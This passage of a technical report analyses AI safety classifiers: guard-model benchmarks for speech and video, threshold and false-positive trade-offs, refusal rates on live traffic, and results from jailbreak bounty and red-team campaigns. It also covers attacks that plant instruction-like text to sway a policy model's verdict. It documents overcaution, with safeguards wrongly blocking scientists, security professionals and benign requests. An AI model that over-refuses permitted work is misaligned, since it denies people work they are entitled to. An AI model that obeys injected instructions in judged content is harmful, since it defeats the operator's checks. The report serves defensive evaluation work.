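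The reward for each attempt is:

R = R_acc − R_con

R_acc gives 0.5 for the correct label on the prompt and 0.5 for the correct label on the response. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward at all. R_con is a penalty for long answers, which applies only when both labels are correct:

R_con = 0.4 × tanh(max(0, L − 250) / 250)

L is the length of the answer in tokens, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the answer gets longer. If both labels are correct and the answer has 500 tokens, the penalty is 0.4 × tanh(1) = 0.30 and the reward is 0.70. The penalty favors short answers, but because it never exceeds 0.4, a long answer with two correct labels always gets a higher reward than an answer with only one.

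This shortened the seven-billion-parameter version's average answer from 280 tokens to 177, while F1 rose by about one point on both prompts and responses. Writing 177 tokens before each verdict is still slow for a live conversation, so the classifier is better suited to finished recordings.

### Results for speech and video

The table gives F1 for the seven-billion-parameter versions. A dash means that the team didn't report a result for that benchmark.

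| Benchmark | Medium | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox | Speech labelled for toxicity | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| WildGuardMix-TTS | Written prompts converted to speech | 87.8% | – |
| Nemotron audio | Spoken prompts | – | 80.3% |
| VA-SafetyBench, audio | Audio with text | – | 98.5% |
| AdvBench | Spoken harmful requests | – | 100.0% |
| SafeWatch-Bench | Video | 90.9% | – |
| UCF-Crime | Video | – | 89.9% |
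| XD-Violence | Video | – | 95.9% |
| FVC | Debunked and verified user videos | – | 69.1% |
| SafeSora | AI-generated video | 71.8% | 57.9% |
| VA-SafetyBench, video | Video with text | – | 91.4% |

Averages hide most of this variation. GuardReasoner-Omni averages 86.0% on audio, higher than its 82.0% on text and 81.2% on video, but its audio scores range from 45.4% to 100%. The 100% is on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, so a program that always answers "harmful" would get the same score.

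Both classifiers did badly on MuTox. OmniGuard's F1 of 43.7% and accuracy of 75.4% imply that out of every 100 clips, it correctly flagged about 10 and misjudged about 25. Other models did no better. GPT-4o scored 38.7%, and Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model for all four media, scored 35.2%. Since every model had trouble with MuTox, its labels may be part of the problem. MuTox also tests for toxic speech, while most of the other audio sets test for harmful requests, so the low scores don't prove that the models struggle with sound itself.

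On video, GuardReasoner-Omni did worst on SafeSora, the benchmark closest to what an operator of a video generator needs to check. It also did poorly on FVC, where its accuracy was 57.4%. Its F1 there was 69.1%, only slightly above the 66.7% that always answering "harmful" would score if half of the videos were harmful.

The table can't show which classifier is better, because the two teams used the same benchmarks in different ways. For example, Llama Guard 3 scored 65.8% on the text benchmark Aegis 2.0 in OmniGuard's paper and 77.2% in GuardReasoner-Omni's. A 14-point difference on SafeSora could have a similar cause.

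One of OmniGuard's video results also contains an error or an unexplained change of method. The three-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 92.3% and an accuracy of 82.0% on SafeWatch-Bench. With that accuracy, the highest possible F1 is 2 × 82 / (2 × 82 + 18) = 90.1%, which would require all the correct verdicts to be on harmful videos.

### How much the sound adds

Many of the high audio scores come from tests where the words alone reveal the harm. WildGuardMix-TTS, for example, consists of written prompts that a speech generator reads out. A good transcript would contain everything needed to classify them, so a high score doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a threatening tone.

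Training on audio may not have added much either. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained versions of OmniGuard on three media at a time and tested them on all four. The version trained without audio scored an F1 of 65.1% on audio, while the versions trained with it averaged 64.6%. That average is lower partly because it includes a version trained without text, which did worse on WildGuardMix-TTS. Text training evidently helps the classifier judge spoken requests, probably because the base model already represents speech and writing similarly.

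GuardReasoner-Omni's results allow a rough comparison between written and spoken versions of the same content. The Nemotron audio benchmark has 1,928 prompts and 813 responses, the same as the text benchmark Aegis 2.0, so it is presumably a spoken version of Aegis 2.0.

| Seven-billion-parameter version | Text (Aegis 2.0) | Audio (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on prompts | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| F1 on responses | 85.9% | 80.1% |

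If the items are the same, the classifier loses about six points when it processes them as audio. A system that transcribed the speech accurately could avoid most of this loss. PolyGuard, a text classifier, scored 87.3% on the written prompts. Transcription errors would probably lower its score on speech, but it could lose some accuracy and still do as well as classifying the audio directly.

This comparison weakens the argument for replacing transcription altogether. Zhu, Liu and colleagues are right that transcripts lose information, but the audio classifiers they compared with GuardReasoner-Omni didn't include a transcriber followed by a good text classifier. That combination may still be the better choice for requests whose harm is in the words. A classifier that uses sound is more useful for threats, cloned voices and background noise, and the operator should test it on recordings where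 those features change the correct label.

### One model or several

A single classifier is simpler to maintain and can judge different media together, but the evidence that it is also more accurate is mixed. On text prompts, the best version of GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 83.8%, slightly below the 84.3% of Qwen3Guard, a text-only classifier. On images, it averaged 92.4%, compared with 76.1% for an earlier image classifier, GuardReasoner-VL. But nearly half of the image items came from SPA-VL, a dataset that also supplied some of GuardReasoner-Omni's training data. On the three image-only benchmarks, it led by less than six points on two and trailed on the third. OmniGuard averaged about 75% on images in its own tests, roughly the same as a general-purpose model more than 30 times its size.

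For video, there is a direct comparison with a specialised classifier, SafeWatch. Its developers published only accuracy, so the table uses that measure:

| Benchmark | SafeWatch | GuardReasoner-Omni, seven billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 96.4% | 89.7% |
| XD-Violence | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| FVC | 79.8% | 57.4% |

SafeWatch was clearly more accurate on two of the three benchmarks, and the scores on the third, XD-Violence, were close. An operator that checks only video would have good reason to prefer a specialised model, if it could get one. SafeWatch is closed-source, so Zhu, Liu and colleagues had to use its published results.

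The main advantage of a single model should be that it can judge different media together, but neither OmniGuard's nor GuardReasoner-Omni's listed training data includes the most common combination, video with its own soundtrack. OmniGuard's combined samples pair text with images, while GuardReasoner-Omni's mainly pair text with one other medium. Suppose a video shows someone mixing two liquids while a voice explains how to make a toxic gas. A classifier could miss the danger in the silent video and find only part of the instructions in the audio. An operator could test for this by giving the classifier the video alone, the audio alone and then both, using examples where only the combination violates the policy.

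## Thresholds and wrongly blocked content

A classifier's score has no effect until the operator attaches an action to it. Lowering the threshold for that action catches more violations but also blocks more harmless content, whether the content is text, speech or video.

### From a score to an action

A service can monitor a message as well as pass or block it. Anthropic's cybersecurity checks on Fable 5 allow some prompts, monitor others and block the rest, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A block can also take several forms. Fable usually switches to a weaker model when a message is flagged, but users can turn this off, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. A flag then pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message. The system refuses outright any request that tries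 to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

The table uses invented figures for one classifier on a million exchanges, 100 of which violate the policy:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations missed | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.20% | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0.50% | 1 | 5,000 |

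Suppose the operator considers one missed violation as bad as 100 wrongful blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 is then worthwhile, because it adds about 27 wrongful blocks for each extra violation caught (400 / 15). Lowering it again to 0.5 isn't, because that adds 500 for each one (1,500 / 3). An operator worried about biological weapons might still lower it to 0.3 and accept 3,000 more wrongful blocks to catch a single extra violation.

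A threshold of 0.5 may look like the natural choice, but it rarely means "as likely harmful as not" on live traffic. Imagine a classifier whose training data was half harmful and whose scores are accurate probabilities for such data. If a share π of live traffic violates the policy, the odds that an item with score s is a violation are:

live odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

When one exchange in 10,000 violates the policy, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.01% probability of a violation, and a score of 0.99 to about 1%. The probability reaches 50% only at a score of 0.9999. Mistral used a threshold of 0.5 in its benchmark tests of *Shieldstral*, but an operator would need to choose a new one for its own traffic.

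### Rare violations and wrong flags

Most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is good, as in the second row of the table. The classifier catches 95 of the 100 violations, but it also flags 0.05% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 500, so its precision is 95 / 595, or 16%. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, the same classifier would flag about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and precision would fall to 95 / 3,895, or 2.4%.

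In general, with recall R and false positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Catching all 100 violations would raise precision from 16% to only 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 28%. Benchmark results can mislead because precision also depends on the share of items that are harmful. The classifier with 16% precision on live traffic would have 99.9% precision on a test set where half the items are harmful.

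The precision an operator needs depends on what it does with flagged content. At 16% precision, the system flags about five harmless exchanges for every violation. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends the request to a weaker model, but an operator that banned accounts automatically would ban mostly innocent people. Requiring several flags before a ban helps less than expected, because a toxicologist whose legitimate work triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again the next day.

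### Calibration on harmless conversations

Operators can measure false positives before launch by running the classifier on conversations they believe to be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. To do this with 10,000 conversations, an operator would rank them by score and put the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Setting each classifier's threshold this way gives them all the same flag rate on this set, so the operator can compare how many attacks each one catches.

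Ten flags are too few to set the threshold precisely, since the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With a million conversations, the uncertainty would be small. The method also assumes that almost nothing in the collection violates the policy. That is reasonable for a policy on nerve agents, but for one on insults or sexual content, an operator would first have to remove the real violations to avoid setting the threshold too high.

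Anthropic's first system needed two thresholds, one for prompts and one for responses. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits, the last two of them fairly loose:

- At most a 0.5-point increase in false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns, compared with the protected model alone.
- A false positive rate of at most 5% on single WildChat queries.
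- At most a 5-point increase on OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much.

Some wrongful blocks are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that it blocks them anyway. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An operator can shrink the margin by raising the threshold, which lets more violations through, or by retraining the classifier to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately.

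Anthropic presents its August biology update, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%, as an improvement of the second kind. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses). But the announcement gives no recall figure for either version, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

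### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for five systems on its own traffic. These rates include correct refusals, but violations are so rare that nearly all the refused requests were presumably harmless.

| System | Protected model | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 0.38% |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
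| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Production design with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

The first figure comes from Sharma and colleagues and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues. The first two rows describe different deployments of the same basic design. The system with the 0.38% figure enforced a policy on chemical weapons alone. Its figure is the increase in refusals over those the protected model already made, measured on 5,000 random conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true rate could be roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The system with the 0.073% figure also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, guarded a different model and was calibrated differently.

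Cunningham and colleagues compare the production design's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a reduction of almost 87%. They also report 0.073% for the older design, and the reduction from that figure is about a third.

Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities least often in the production design, but it had a higher refusal rate than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system. The difference is only about 14 refusals per 100,000 requests, and the systems guarded different models, whose users may make different requests.

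The refusal rate depends on the policy as well as the classifier. An early prototype, which Anthropic tuned for robustness with little regard for harmless users, refused about 44% of traffic. When Sharma and colleagues later applied their improved method to that prototype's broader weapons policy, the rate was 1.74%, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

Flag rates on WildChat only roughly predicted refusal rates on real traffic. Anthropic set both the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of real traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Two classifiers that flag the same share of a calibration set can differ by about a factor of two in use.

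### Testing in shadow mode

An operator can run the classifier in shadow mode, which records its flags on live traffic without enforcing them, to find such differences before they affect anyone. Anthropic tested the production design this way for a month, so the 0.05% is the share of requests that the system would have refused.

The operator can use the recorded scores to calculate the flag rate at any other threshold without a new test. Reviewers can also check a sample of the flags to estimate precision. If they examine 200 flags and find 32 real violations, the estimated precision is 16%, give or take about 5 percentage points.

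Shadow mode is much worse at measuring missed violations. In the earlier example, the classifier misses five violations in a million exchanges, so a reviewer who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges would probably find none. Operators need red-teaming or a prepared test set to estimate recall.

People also behave differently once the system acts on the classifier's decisions. A user whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it three times and trigger three more flags, while an attacker will look for wording that passes. Because a shadow classifier doesn't block anything, the operator has to keep an existing safeguard running during the test.

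### Scientists and security professionals

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, and every refusal falls on the 1% of requests that concern biology, it refuses 5% of biology requests. If refusals were independent, a biologist who sends 20 requests in a session would have about a 64% chance of at least one refusal.

Sharma and colleagues measured this effect on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, in addition to the 3.6% that the protected model refused by itself. This increase in refusals is about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The experts who could benefit most from a capable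 model are therefore the most likely to be wrongly blocked. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small classifiers handle advanced chemistry poorly.

Fable 5's launch in June 2026 led to many complaints. An immunologist reported that the word "cancer" triggered the biology check, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The same article lists a bug report from a user who wanted help editing a résumé for a job in application security. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) quotes a security professional who wrote that Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. These complaints show which kinds of work the checks disrupted, but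 they can't establish an error rate, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post about it.

The blocks also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, which refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's results for the next version give a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lower scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which differs only in its safeguards, scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but it may also understate the safeguards' effect, because a weaker model completed the cybersecurity tasks they blocked.

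Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Blocking vulnerability research was correct under the old rules, so interventions can fall even if the classifier is no better at applying its rules.

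Anthropic still deliberately blocks research in virology, toxicology and molecular design, even by professional biologists. A classifier that blocks a vaccine developer is following this policy, so the block doesn't count as a false positive. Lowering the false positive rate won't help that developer until the policy changes.

### Languages

A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates across languages. Suppose a classifier's logits for harmless English prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the top 0.1%. If the logits for harmless prompts in another language follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation, the threshold flags 1.8% of them, 18 times the English rate. If that language makes up 1% of traffic, the overall rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%, which the operator could easily miss. Measuring false positives separately for each language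 would reveal the problem. Separate thresholds could then correct it, but attackers might switch to the language with the most lenient threshold.

Shieldstral's F1 on prompts was 91.4% in English and 55.5% in Indonesian, which suggests that such gaps can be large, but F1 doesn't show whether the errors are misses or wrongful blocks. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on content safety is less advanced in other languages than in English, and *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2026) adds that most filters overlook cultural context. The latter paper's Arabic and English filter was trained on more than 468,000 prompts and responses, which a panel of language models had scored for harmlessness and cultural awareness. Such a filter may suit Arabic speakers better, though it has to turn contested cultural norms into a score.

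Pakzad and Nissani (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describe tests on conversations about asylum and refugee life. Native speakers judged language models' answers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the researchers turned the recurring failures into written policies in English and Farsi. The policy models gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi, so an operator with one threshold could block an answer in one language and pass it in the other. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports the underlying test.

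The policy models also approved many answers whose facts they could not check, such as whether an aid organisation exists. In a workshop, 35 participants compared policy models with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. Checking the facts raised the score of one answer about asylum. In another case, it exposed an error and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline.

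### Abuse and identity

People who describe abuse use many of the same words as people who commit it. For example, someone might write, "My ex says he'll kill me if I leave. How do I save his messages for the police?" The message contains a death threat, but the writer is reporting it. The same problem arises for a hate speech classifier when a gay man repeats the insults he heard at work.

Anthropic's refusal rates cover weapons classifiers, so they don't show how often a classifier wrongly blocks a victim's report of a threat or slur. Shieldstral's paired training questions should teach it which group a text attacks, but it would need different examples to learn that a victim's account is harmless. An operator could test for this error with pairs of messages, one containing a threat or slur and the other reporting it, and measure the false positive rate on the reports alone.

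### Feedback, appeals and trusted access

Users can contest a block only if they know about it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" after it reversed its plan to weaken some answers without telling users. Users now see a notice and can report a mistaken block through a feedback button. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but they aren't appeals that could reverse the decision on a particular request.

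The notice may also confuse users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again.

A wrongful block can also cost the customer money. Where Anthropic bills by usage, it charges for biology requests that it blocks before producing any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic can also lose business over blocks. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less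 on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

To reduce false positives, Anthropic also considers how much it trusts the user's account, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This could help an established security company whose prompts look like an attacker's, but a new customer with the same prompts may have to wait to earn that trust.

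Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted users exemptions for work that the policy blocks on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for the model through the company's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists can seek advanced capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers." It offers a less restricted service to select institutions after considering their biosafety and security controls.

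Vetting uses information that no classifier can get from a prompt, such as whether the person works in a licensed laboratory. But it helps only people who can pass it. OpenAI's programme requires a service agreement with the company, and as of September 2026 Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it planned to expand access. A student or an independent researcher with the same harmless question may still have to use the weaker model.

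## How well the classifiers withstand attack

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can change a blocked request, try again and keep whatever works. Recall on a fixed test set doesn't measure this, because nobody revised the test items after seeing the classifier's verdicts.

### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

A classifier that stops 99% of 10,000 recorded attacks still lets 100 through. An attacker who finds one of those 100 can use it repeatedly, so their success rate may be closer to 100% than to 1%.

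*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection with fixed attacks, then with adaptive attacks, which a program revised after each result. The defences that scored best on the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks got past most of the defences that had stopped a fixed attack. The fixed attack was too weak to test defences on some models. It succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence in place, so any defence would have looked nearly perfect.

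The networking company Cisco found a similar problem when it tested jailbreaks on 15 commercial models. Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attackers who could adapt over several turns succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. A model's single-prompt result didn't reliably predict its multi-turn result.

### Anthropic's test design

Anthropic therefore pays people to attack its classifiers. It recruits them through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Cunningham and colleagues describe the procedure:

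1. Participants get access to the protected model and eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight.
2. A model without safeguards answers the same questions. Language models use its answers to write a rubric for each question, a list of the key facts that a useful answer would contain.
3. Language models grade the participants' answers against the rubrics. An answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the unprotected model's score.
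4. An attack that succeeds on six or more of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

For example, if the unprotected model typically scores 10 points on a question, the answer an attacker gets must score at least 5. The rubric matters because a model can comply with a request and still give a vague or wrong answer.

The main result is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, so that campaigns of different sizes can be compared. Anthropic excludes participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their requests, because those participants may have been using their access for other work. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

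### The first results, from 2025

Sharma and colleagues used an earlier version of this test, with ten questions and a top reward of $15,000. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in half the detail of an unrestricted model, and nine answered more than six at that standard. When the answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report answered more than five. The questions varied greatly in difficulty. Four reports succeeded on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest, so the choice of questions can change the result considerably.

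Sharma and colleagues concluded that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rubric, and that many of the answers in them were less useful than the scores implied. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' requests against different setups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

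Partial success may be of little use to an attacker, because making a weapon takes many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of such an answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which they aren't for someone with a universal jailbreak, because success on one step makes success on the next likely.

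The prototype in this test blocked too much ordinary traffic to be a usable product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

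Success was easier in the demonstration than it would be in a real attack, for two reasons. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas the operator of a live service could update them or investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

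### Four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues applied the eight-question test to four systems. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts assuming that discoveries are independent.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
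| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production design with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The rate of vulnerabilities found per attempt falls from each system to the next, but the intervals overlap heavily. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The production design's single vulnerability is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the oldest system. The evidence that it is better than the two systems in between is weaker still, because with one more discovery its rate would no longer have been lower than theirs.

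The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance 4% to 5% of the time. All three judge the response together with the prompt, so the results support that change more strongly than any ranking of the three.

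Other differences between the campaigns complicate the comparison. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. Anthropic also stopped deducting credits for each attempt, which may have encouraged careless attempts and so lowered the rate.

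The protected models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much for the first two systems, because in earlier tests robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. They don't test that assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose own refusals could explain some of the production design's result.

The time needed to find a vulnerability is also inconclusive. Participants worked on the production design for an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find. Anthropic points out that the quickest discovery in each of the other three systems took less time. But because the production design had only one discovery, 30 hours is also its average, and the two-stage system's average was slightly longer, at 33 hours.

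### Whether a universal jailbreak exists

Participants in the bounty programme found four attacks on the oldest system that produced answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. By the participants' own estimates, these attacks took an average of 27 hours' work. Participants found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the two-stage system or the production design.

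Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's own result, no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, was therefore misleading.

The production design faced 198,000 attempts, compared with 695,000 for the oldest system. The attempts on the oldest system produced four universal jailbreaks. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, so a campaign of that size would find none about 32% of the time, even against the oldest system.

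Whether red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the production design depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define one as a jailbreak that works on a majority of the questions, and the red-teamers' one high-risk vulnerability meets that definition because it worked on six or seven of the eight. Anthropic says that no red-teamer has discovered a universal jailbreak for this design, and none did get answers to all eight questions.

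### Accuracy lost under attack

Disguising a question to get it past a classifier can make the protected model less accurate, because the model has to deal with the disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other.

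The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. The loss grows when a task has several steps. At these accuracies, the chance of getting all five steps of a task right would fall from 22% to 0.4% with the first attack and 2.8% with the second, if errors were independent. A novice might not notice which step was wrong.

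A service can't rely on this loss of ability for protection. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, since the two they tested differed so much. OpenAI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 supports this, because it seems to have reduced the model's ability on cybersecurity tasks little or not at all.

### Misdirecting the policy model

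An attacker can also target the policy-conditioned classifier itself, which should take instructions only from the operator's policy. If the content it is judging includes wording that resembles an instruction, a classifier trained to follow instructions may obey it and return the verdict the attacker wants.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. It then tested whether user messages could make the model break a rule set at a higher level. The table compares the two safeguard models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Higher scores are better.

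| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist a prompt injection | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withhold a phrase forbidden by the system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Withhold a phrase forbidden by the developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Protect a password in the system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
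| Protect a password in the developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

The safeguard models protected passwords well but were worse than the original models at withholding a forbidden phrase. The phrase test better reflects the risk to a classifier, since an attacker wants to make it output "safe" when it shouldn't. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why the safeguard models tend to do worse.

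These scores come from chat use, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for gpt-oss-safeguard, so they don't show how often an attacker could change a verdict. They suggest that specialised training on policies doesn't necessarily make a model better at ignoring instructions in the content. They also support the advice in OpenAI's guide to put the policy in the system message, because the smaller model withheld the phrase more reliably there.

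An operator can measure how easily instructions in the checked content sway a classifier by adding instruction-like text to items with known labels and counting how many verdicts change. Restricting the output to "yes" or "no" wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker may only need the classifier to give the wrong answer. Open weights also help attackers, who can practise on a private copy without risking an account.

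An activation probe doesn't follow written instructions, and Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The bounty result for the production design is consistent with this, but that system also used a text classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the probe alone would withstand attacks.

### Outside evaluations

Outside evaluators usually test a whole service, so their results reflect both refusal training and any classifiers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute typically took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other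 harmful content. The strength of a service's weapons safeguards is evidently a poor guide to how well it enforces its other rules.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), using 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, four covering weapons and one covering cybersecurity.

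| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports that components of some successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories. Developers of the weaker models could therefore stop many attacks with defences that other companies already use.

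None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still about 0.4%. Timm and colleagues could have assembled more than 100 million attacks from the same parts, and 0.4% of those would be about 400,000. Their test was demanding, but it left out every method that adapts to its target, and those methods are the most likely to succeed. They include an automated technique, announced by UK AISI in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against what the institute calls the "best defended systems".

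Anthropic's bounty programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards let attackers adapt. According to the security news site SC Media, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The public campaign was about half the size of the one for the production design, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence that none exists.

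More recent models still fail on individual requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
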